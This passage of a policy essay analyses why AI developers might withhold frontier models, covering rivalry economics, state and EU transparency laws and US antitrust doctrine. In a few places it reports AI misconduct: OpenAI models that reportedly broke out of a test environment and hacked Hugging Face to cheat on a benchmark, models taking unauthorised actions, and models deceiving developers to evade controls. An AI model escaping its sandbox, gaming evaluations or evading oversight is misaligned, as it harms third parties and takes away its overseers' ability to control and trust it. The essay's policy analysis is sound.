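Real people do not act independently, since one resignation can prompt others. A company would also choose the five people it trusts most, which would make the secret last even longer.

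Companies do not seem close to that point. The employees who signed the July letter and those who spoke to Mills evidently knew a good deal about what their companies were building. People still supervise the research that Claude "leads" at Anthropic, so they can see what it is for. Running a frontier model also takes engineers, security staff and a large data centre. Still, Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest a trend towards secrecy, and a company could go further by letting only its leaders use a model.

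RAND advises reducing the number of people who can copy a model's weights. A company could do that and still tell all its staff what the model can do and who is using it. If it chose to restrict that information too, whistleblower laws would protect fewer people, because fewer would know about any misuse. If AI agents also did most of the work, much of the evidence of misuse would be in computer logs, and the executives under suspicion might control who could read them.

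## Whether rivalry discourages withholding

Even if nobody leaks a withheld model, competition might push its developer to sell access to it. A company that withholds its best model gives up the revenue from selling access, and its customers can go to a rival. This is probably the best reason to expect withholding to stay rare without new laws. But rivalry also drives down the price of access, so a developer loses less by not selling it.

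### What a developer gives up and gains

A developer that withholds a new model gives up the extra profit from selling access to it alongside its older ones. In return, it can use the model to build products that competitors cannot match with weaker models. Rivals also cannot distil the model or use it in their research, and the developer can offer partners or governments access in exchange for something it wants.

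Only the gains from exclusive use count here. A developer can sell a model and use it internally at the same time, so the ordinary benefits of internal use are no reason to withhold. Withholding pays if:

*e* × (*L* − *d*) > *s* × *L*

- *L* is the lead, in months, until a rival sells a comparable model.
- *s* is the monthly profit the developer gives up by not selling access.
- *e* is the extra monthly profit from being the only user.
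- *d* is the number of months before exclusive use starts to pay, because products take time to build. If the lead is shorter than *d*, the gain is zero.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *s* is $400 million, *e* is $700 million and *d* is three months:

| Lead | Gain from exclusive use | Profit given up | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | $0 | about $640 million | Sell |
| 4 months | $700 million | $1.6 billion | Sell |
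| 7 months | $2.8 billion | $2.8 billion | Either |
| 12 months | $6.3 billion | $4.8 billion | Withhold |
| 24 months | $14.7 billion | $9.6 billion | Withhold |

The break-even lead is *e* × *d* ÷ (*e* − *s*), here seven months. If *s* is larger than *e*, withholding never pays. This formula leaves out some lasting effects. Customers who adopt the developer's products may stay after the lead ends, and customers who leave because they can't get the withheld model may not come back.

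The journalist Alex Kantrowitz describes a different pattern in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*. He thinks a company with a long lead should sell access at a high markup. A company with a narrow lead, as he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have, may do best to keep its model to itself and build products that competitors can't. If several companies are nearly tied, each should compete on products, since its model doesn't stand out.

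His cases fit the inequality if the price of access depends on the competition. A company two years ahead can charge a lot, and if *s* rises to $800 million, the company gives up $19.2 billion by withholding and gains only $14.7 billion, so it should sell. If close rivals push *s* down to $100 million, the break-even lead drops to three and a half months, and withholding is worthwhile even with a four-month lead. In a near tie, *L* is close to zero and there is nothing to gain from exclusivity.

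Rivalry discourages withholding by shortening a developer's lead, but also encourages it by lowering the price of access. Kantrowitz expects the price effect to grow, because he counts five to seven companies that may end up at the frontier, including some that care less about profit. He admits that withholding would probably "demolish" the developers' revenue from selling access, just as they prepare to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea, saying he wants to put the technology "in everyone's hands".

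Scarce computing power also lowers *s*. Ray Data Co's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* (2026) summarizes an article by Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery, who argues that AI chips will always be fully used, so serving a customer means giving up whatever else the chips could have done. If selling access earns $400 million a month but the same chips would produce $300 million worth of research a month, the developer gives up only $100 million a month by not selling.

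The investor Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz predicted in April 2026 that it was "only a matter of time" before model makers kept the most powerful models to themselves and everyone else got smaller, distilled versions. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap is starting to look a lot like* notes that he sits on the board of Cursor, a coding company that buys Anthropic's models and competes with its Claude Code, so he has a stake in the matter.

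Developers want to sell products as well as models. Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners for its Claude Design tool, then added features shortly before launch that made the tool a direct competitor, The Decoder reports. Figma pulled out. But Claude Code came to earn more than Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot while Anthropic was still selling models to Cursor. Anthropic did not need an exclusive model to win Claude Code's customers, so *e* may be much smaller than the total profit from a successful product.

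### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, including Claude 3 Opus, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. The longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. If seven weeks were a typical lead over a rival, few companies would have time to profit from withholding their best models.

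But Epoch counts a new leader even when the same company made the previous one. For example, o1 took the lead from OpenAI's own o1-mini. In 2025, OpenAI's o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led in turn, which kept the company on top for seven months, from 16 April until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. That is long enough to break even in the illustration above.

The index also has the opposite problem, because a rival can have a comparable model without taking first place. Epoch treats any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, it was 5 points ahead of Anthropic's best released model, Claude Opus 4.7, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. Anthropic closed the gap in 47 days with Claude Fable 5. Epoch first put Fable 5 one point ahead, as ProPakistani reported in June, and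 later put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by a fraction of a point, but the two models were level for a customer.

The contest remained close in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 62 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the new Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than the previous version.

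In a market like this, a company that stops selling loses customers quickly. Anthropic has cut off competitors several times, including OpenAI in August 2025 and xAI in January 2026. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that refusing to supply a customer hurts the customer badly only if it has no other supplier to turn to. At the time, a coding company that lost access to Claude Opus 4.5 could switch to GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3, which were about as good.

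All these comparisons cover released models, and a company could have a much longer lead in what it keeps.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of partners instead of releasing it. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). According to Carvão's *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026), the partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release.

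Some observers doubted that safety was the reason Anthropic restricted the model. On the day of the announcement, the newsletter writer Ben Pouladian argued in *The Compute Confession* (2026) that Anthropic lacked the hardware to run it widely. A month later, Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that this suspicion had grown as Anthropic's services became less reliable and outside tests made the model look less exceptional. Anthropic said that safety was its only reason. The two explanations are compatible, because a company with no spare chips gives up little by restricting a dangerous model. Anthropic hasn't published the capacity figures that would show how much it gave up.

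AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly* reports that Anthropic estimated other developers were 6 to 18 months from comparable hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on CAISI's browser-exploit benchmark, but AISI treats the two models as part of the same jump in hacking ability. Anyone could now buy much of the capability that Anthropic was restricting, which made the restriction less useful for safety and more costly for Anthropic.

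On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, said the company felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". When Fable 5 detects risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, it openly redirects them to a weaker model (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5 after being*).

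Rivalry may have ended the restriction, since GPT-5.5 had by then been on sale for almost seven weeks. But Anthropic had also announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to go public, and companies preparing to do that want to show investors growing sales. The safeguards clearly affected what Anthropic released. It did not match OpenAI by putting Mythos Preview on sale, and the public still could not use Mythos 5, the sister model documented alongside Fable 5. Anthropic most likely wanted a release soon because of commercial pressure, and the safeguards made it acceptable. Customers got most of the general ability, while Anthropic continued to restrict the hacking skills.

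### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later than planned because it added safety tests after finding that the model might reach OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI released the model in September but held back its strongest hacking abilities.

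OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September and later said that it needed more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas, afirmam funcionários da* (2026). Rivals kept releasing models. Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks, and Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on the Artificial Analysis index at a lower price per token. If competition alone determined releases, OpenAI would have had good reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

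OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, on 17 November. It was OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, and OpenAI added monitoring and stricter filters, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). A day later, OpenAI still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back, so rivalry didn't end that restriction. Rivalry may have hurried the replacement, but OpenAI has published nothing that distinguishes the effect of commercial pressure from that of better safety results.

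In the meantime, customers could buy GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model of the same generation. This resembles Casado's prediction that outsiders will get the smaller version while the developer keeps the larger one. The arrangement lasted only weeks before OpenAI released a stronger flagship.

These two histories are weak evidence about how rivalry affects a developer that intends to keep a model to itself permanently. Both companies planned to sell something similar once they could, and both announced what they were holding back. Rivalry can shorten a delay that a company already wants to end, but it has less effect on a company that makes more from using a model exclusively than from selling it.

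### The limits on Claude Fable 5

A developer can keep an advantage in AI research by withholding only some of a model's abilities. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, that it had limited the model's usefulness for building competing frontier models. The limits covered work such as building pipelines for a model's initial training, writing software that spreads training over many machines, and designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was that recent models can accelerate their own development and that it did not want to help the developers most willing to break its terms of service.

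Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and would not tell the user. Anthropic described three ways of doing this:

- changing the prompt before it reached the model
- adjusting the model's internal calculations with "steering vectors", which push its behaviour in a chosen direction
- lightly retraining a small number of parameters

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* reports that the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those figures are a poor measure of competitive importance, because only a few organisations build frontier models.

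Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai, a nonprofit research group, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. He argued that the frontier would therefore advance anyway and power would be shared less equally. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly.

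Anthropic apologised the next day. It said it would now visibly send flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and give developers using its API a reason for each refusal. It kept the limits, citing its ban on building competing systems, which it called standard in the industry, and the danger of helping foreign adversaries catch up in AI chips and software (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their*).

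Public pressure thus made the limits visible to users but did not give them more access. Visible limits are still better for competitors than hidden ones, because a researcher who knows that a model has refused can use another one instead of possibly wasting weeks on a deliberately weakened answer.

Howard suggested reversing the policy, so that the company with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. He thought this would stop the frontier from advancing. It would probably only slow the advance, since a follower could use the leading model to overtake its developer, and the promise would then apply to the new leader. Outsiders would also have to trust the leader's account of what it does on its own computers. But the proposal addresses exclusive use inside the company, an advantage that ordinary competition does not remove.

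### When several companies withhold

The lead in the inequality ends when a rival sells a comparable model. If the rival builds one but also withholds it, the first developer loses no customers to it. This matters because a few developers dominate the market. Brookings cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received almost 90% of business spending on AI models at the end of 2025. All three already forbid customers to use their services to build competing models.

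Each company would be tempted to break ranks and win the others' customers. Whether it did would depend on how fast they could respond. Suppose, again for illustration, that two companies have equally good unreleased models and each earns $500 million a month from exclusive products. If one of them starts selling access, it earns $900 million a month until the other does the same, after which both earn only $200 million. Over a year:

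| Company's choice | Its profit over the year |
|---|---|
| Both keep withholding | $6 billion |
| It sells, and the rival follows after 1 month | $3.1 billion |
| It sells, and the rival follows after 9 months | $8.7 billion |

A company that has been withholding a model gains by starting to sell it only if its rival needs more than about five months to respond. Rivals that can follow quickly normally make withholding less attractive, but here they make it safer, because a company that starts selling will soon face competition. Companies that already have finished models could respond very quickly. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters report based on people familiar with the matter, OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told his staff to speed up a competing product. They released ChatGPT two weeks later.

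Companies can all withhold their best models without agreeing to do so, and competition law is usually stricter about agreements than about similar decisions that companies make separately. But withholding gets harder to sustain with every extra company that can build a comparable model. A developer with few customers has little to lose by selling, and one that makes its money elsewhere may not mind low prices. Open-weight models would also limit what the withholding companies could earn from exclusive products, as long as open-weight developers kept publishing.

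Rivalry can even be a reason to withhold if, as Stix and colleagues argue, selling the best model helps competitors with their own research. In the inequality, *e* rises with the value of slowing rivals down. Each company then races to improve its internal model, largely out of public view. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, but were reportedly also working on more powerful models. The limits on Fable 5 show that at least one company already wants to keep help with AI research from competitors.

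### Agreements to slow down

Staff at the leading companies increasingly want to slow the race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. A company that slows alone gives up its position and may not make the world much safer.

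Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that developers must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace development at the frontier and said that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators.

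OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went into more detail in an essay on 22 November. He called for "common limits" across the industry, with progress beyond them depending on how well developers understand their models' behaviour. He also published figures on OpenAI's progress in pretraining, the initial stage of training. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) reports that Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field would agree on limits. Neither company has promised to stop at a particular level.

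The safety case is serious. Freedom Bunker also reports that in July a group of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal benchmark. One of them was an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and keeping it off the market did not protect Hugging Face. If developers are also finding it harder to read their models' reasoning, they need time to develop better ways to monitor them, and competition discourages them from taking that time. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki calls it "absurd" to race ahead no matter what once one takes the stakes seriously.

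Whether such an agreement eases worries about concentrated power depends largely on what it limits. If companies agree only to delay releases, each can keep improving its internal model without fear that a competitor will take its customers, which would remove much of the commercial pressure to sell. If they agree to limit capabilities, including those of internal models, their withheld models pull ahead more slowly. Amodei and Pachocki both mean a limit on capabilities, and Anthropic's position that an internal model isn't automatically safe also supports one. But outsiders can observe a delayed release much more easily than slower internal progress, so a limit on capabilities needs evaluators with access to the models and training records.

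A real slowdown would also help followers who don't take part. If the leading companies halved their progress on Epoch's index to 7 points a year while open-weight developers continued at 14, the early-2026 average gap of 8 points would close in about 14 months. Capability would spread widely, but developers outside the agreement would have models as strong as the leaders', so the leaders would be under pressure to abandon the agreement well before then.

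## Transparency duties on models used internally

An agreement to limit internal models works only if someone outside the companies can see those models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to report on internal use, and European law may require it too. The reports go to government offices, usually as summaries, and cover catastrophic risk. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public that it has a better model than the one it sells.

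### What triggers a duty in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) attaches different duties to training, deployment and internal use:

- Training brings a company under the law. A "frontier developer" is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If the company also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use.
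- Deployment triggers a public report on the particular model. To deploy a model means to make it "available to a third party", whether to use, copy, modify or build into other software. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part.
- Internal use triggers a confidential report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

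A developer may therefore have to publish the report even if it sells nothing. Releasing a model to only forty partners counts as deployment, unless the partners have it mainly to help develop or evaluate it. If only the developer's own staff use the model, the developer never has to publish the report.

The confidential summaries only have to cover "any" assessments the developer makes, so a developer that assesses little has little to summarise. The published framework limits this problem, because it must explain how the developer assesses internal use, and the law requires the developer to follow it. But the framework only has to cover a review of the risks when the developer decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and the law doesn't define "extensively". In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper point out that the word could refer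 to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, or how heavily the company relies on its outputs.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that New York amended the Act at the last minute to bring it closer to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The later amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of California's definitions but gives officials a slightly larger role. A developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the state's agreement. Officials may also pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's clause on sharing covers incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention the summaries.

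New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. It doesn't have to list the company's models, although officials could ask for more information. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a company might avoid it for a withheld model by training and running the model elsewhere and blocking its New York staff from using it.

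### What officials and the public see

Illinois passed the third of these laws, SB 315, with votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It also takes effect in January 2027. The reporting rules are similar:

| Law | Who receives reports on internal use | Can the public see them? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | No, they are exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million per violation |
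| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No, they are also exempt | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | No, they are confidential | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office, if the Act covers the model | Not in general | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

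In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. California's maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that must file summaries. The EU's maximum is much larger, but a company that uses a model only internally can argue that the Act doesn't apply.

Officials also have little way of checking what they receive. Kwon and Casper note that California and New York ask for summaries, not the test results or methods behind them. Internal models also change quickly. A company could assess a model in January, then train it further every day in February, connect it to new tools and make specialised copies. Each change might be too small to count as a substantial modification under the company's own criteria, but by March the model could do much more than the one assessed. Customers want the models they buy to stay stable, which gives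 a developer a reason to issue separate versions that others can test, but nobody inside the company asks for that stability.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" faster. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers it, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use, which the Illinois law also requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But California and New York define these incidents narrowly. An incident that doesn't cause death, injury or a catastrophe counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether July's attack on Hugging Face, in which an unreleased OpenAI model took part, would qualify.

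### The Illinois audits

Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must report whether the developer complied, recommend improvements and assess its internal controls (DLA Piper, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law also has rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the audit reports. California and New York only require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors.

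Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper and Wilson Sonsini write that it covers the rules on frontier AI frameworks, while Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* say it covers compliance with the whole Act. On the narrower reading, the auditor would examine how the company manages the risks of internal use but might never compare the quarterly summaries with what staff did.

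Either way, the audit checks compliance, and the company writes much of what it has to comply with. An auditor could find that a developer had followed its framework perfectly while using a model far more capable than anything on sale. The audit's main value for outsiders is that an independent party would examine the company's records and notice if the company had lied about them.

Drafts of California's SB 53 went further than the final law, which requires no audits and keeps internal use assessments secret. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a draft that would have required annual audits from 2030, leaving time for an auditing industry to grow. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlines an August 2025 draft with an item headed "Internal use assessment publication".

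### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The EU's AI Act separates AI models from AI systems, which combine a model with the software that lets people use it. The difference matters because Article 2 covers anyone who places a system on the market or puts it into service, but for general-purpose models, such as large language models, it mentions only placing on the market. The definitions are:

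- "Placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time. This includes supplying it for "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge.
- "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".

On a quick reading, the Act covers a system that a company uses internally but not the model inside it. That would leave a large gap, because the duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale accidents, apply to general-purpose models. The strictest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, and AI research probably isn't one of them.

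Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the Act probably covers most internal models anyway. His best argument has these steps:

1. A model needs tools, files and permissions to do useful work in a company, so the developer builds it into a system.
2. When staff in the EU start using the system, the developer has put it into service for its own use.
3. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, covers a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. The model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

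Pistillo also cites European Commission guidelines that include a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market.

A developer could point out that recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own. Recital 97 also makes an exception for purely internal processes that the company doesn't need in order to provide "a product or a service to third parties", as long as the use doesn't affect people's rights. A company would struggle to rely on this exception if it used a withheld model to build its next commercial model, but might find it easier if it had stopped selling AI. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and a developer could describe months of internal use in those words.

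Pistillo reads the other research exemptions narrowly. Article 2(6) exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which he takes to mean systems such as a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it. Using AI to speed up work on a commercial product would not count. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system is put into service, so the exemption ends when internal use begins. Pistillo also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which argues for more oversight of internal models, but he concedes that if "placing on the market" includes a company's own use, it means almost the same as "putting into service". He considers the whole question open.

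Location could matter as much as these definitions. An American company could keep a system away from its European staff and argue that it had supplied nothing in the Union. But Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign systems if people use their output in the Union, such as when a California lab sends AI-written research to colleagues in Dublin. It refers only to systems, though, so the duties on models might still not apply.

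### What European regulators would receive

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, has the same problem. It requires a detailed Model Report, with evaluation results, when a developer places a model on the market. For other models, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly the developer's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents, so they conclude that regulators would still not know what specific internal models can do. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own reading of Recital 97, under which most internal models would count as placed on the market and would therefore need a Model Report.

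Regulators might still learn about a withheld model indirectly. In the Model Report for a model on sale, a signatory must describe how it plans to develop that model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so. If it plans to use a withheld model, regulators could infer from the report that the model exists, but the description only has to be "high-level".

Article 52 of the Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the test for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Because the threshold is based on training, the Commission could be warned very early. But a developer that never intends to market the model could again argue that the Act does not apply.

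### Federal law and the White House accord

SB 53 doesn't apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", but state law still seems to govern. In July 2026, DLA Piper described the state laws as an emerging de facto national standard, which would make little sense if Congress had already overridden them.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would go further than the states by letting the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights. With enough computing power, the government could then run the model, so the bill would transfer the capability itself, though only to the government. Kwon and Casper identify two difficulties. The bill bans developers from deploying a model without complying, but the ban applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. Officials also have to know that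 a company has something worth requesting, which is hard to find out when the company sells nothing.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so it does not replace the state laws or give anyone a right to see the auditor's findings.

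### What companies disclose by choice

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview even though the public could not use the model. Anthropic probably had to publish something similar under California's definition of deployment, because dozens of companies had access. A card for a model used only inside the company that developed it would be voluntary.

Developers sometimes disclose internal use afterwards in system cards. Pistillo quotes the card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic wrote that it had used versions of the model "substantially internally before deploying it". He also cites a May 2026 report by METR, which found that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in February and March. With a two-month gap, a developer could finish a model, use it and release it before its next quarterly summary was due. Mills's sources suggest that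 the gap has since grown.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could learn much more, because they could watch a model change from week to week. Kwon and Casper compare AI oversight with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. Unlike those inspectors, AI evaluators have no legal authority and work at the developer's invitation. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, gave the public an estimate of the company's speed-up that no state law requires, but Anthropic could still redact the evidence.

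A company can also publish what a withheld model produces. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In November, Mills reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced by Anthropic's research version of Claude.

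Mathematical proofs are unusually good evidence of a hidden capability, because outsiders can check them without using the model that wrote them. But the company chooses which results to publish. Readers can't tell from a proof how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much computing power it used or how much researchers contributed. A company that wanted to protect a lead in AI research would probably not publish its results in that field.

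### Six months of internal use

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco, with offices in New York, Chicago and Dublin, finishes a model on 1 March 2027. Staff in every office use it for AI research until the end of August, and the company never offers it to anyone else. The company has signed the European code, and no reportable incident occurs.

| Source of the duty | What the developer reveals | Who learns it | When |
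|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | About every three months |
| New York | The same kind of summary | The financial regulator's AI office, and any agency it informs | About every three months |
| Illinois, summaries | The same kind of summary | State emergency agency | About every three months |
| Illinois, audit | Compliance with the law, though the audit may not look back to 2027 | The auditor, then readers of the published report | 2028 at the earliest |
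| EU, if internal use counts as placing on the market | Model Report with evaluation results | AI Office | Around 1 March |
| EU, if it does not | General safety framework | AI Office | Already on file |
| Federal law | No general duty to report | Nobody | Never |
| Company's own choice | Research results, a system card or an evaluator's report | Whoever the company chooses | At any time, or never |

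The public would see the company's general framework but nothing about this model. If the company had sent its previous summaries at the end of February, state officials might first read about the model in late May, halfway through its use. Even then, the summary would not have to name the model or compare it with the ones on sale. The most informative report in the table is the European one, which depends on how the argument over Recital 97 is resolved.

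An official who read a summary and worried about the company's lead could do little with the transparency laws alone. In California, a developer pays a penalty for failing to file, for misleading statements or for ignoring its own framework. A developer that honestly describes a large private lead breaks none of these rules, and SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services stop internal use or order the company to share the model.

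The summary could prompt New York's office to alert the attorney general, or prompt legislators to ask for new powers. The California Legislature hoped for more when it wrote in SB 53 that transparency "can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust". But the summaries are confidential, and a competitor that obtained one would have only a description of the model's risks, without the weights or access to the model. To use the model, the competitor would need a law that can make the developer deal with it.

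## Refusal to deal under United States antitrust law

A competitor that wanted to force a developer to share its model would probably start with the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute. Courts have sometimes used it to make a monopolist supply a rival, but they have been much more reluctant since 2004. They still recognise some exceptions to a company's right to refuse to deal, but almost none covers a model that its developer has never offered to anyone. Developers would take a bigger legal risk if they agreed together to withhold their models than if each decided alone.

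### What Section 2 forbids

Section 2 of the Act makes it illegal to "monopolize" a market or attempt to do so. To prove monopolization, a plaintiff must show that the firm has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power through anticompetitive conduct, not through a better product, skill or luck. A firm has monopoly power if it could profitably raise prices well above the competitive level. An attempt claim requires anticompetitive conduct, an intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success.

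Holding a monopoly is legal. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), usually called *Trinko*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a short period, encourages the risk-taking that produces innovation. A developer does not break antitrust law by building the world's best model through good research, even if no competitor comes close.

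Private plaintiffs must also show an injury to their business or property. Someone who fears that a developer will use its model to gain political power has no such injury. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue without one, but they must still show harm to competition.

### When a monopolist has had to share

A manufacturer may normally choose its customers. The Supreme Court held this in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a case about a soap maker that refused to supply dealers who sold below the prices it had set. The Court said the right applies "in the absence of any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly", a condition that later judges have often left out.

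In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), a group of railroads had bought up the bridges, ferries and terminals at St Louis. Other railroads could hardly get through the city without using them. The Supreme Court ordered the group to admit competitors on fair terms or face dissolution.

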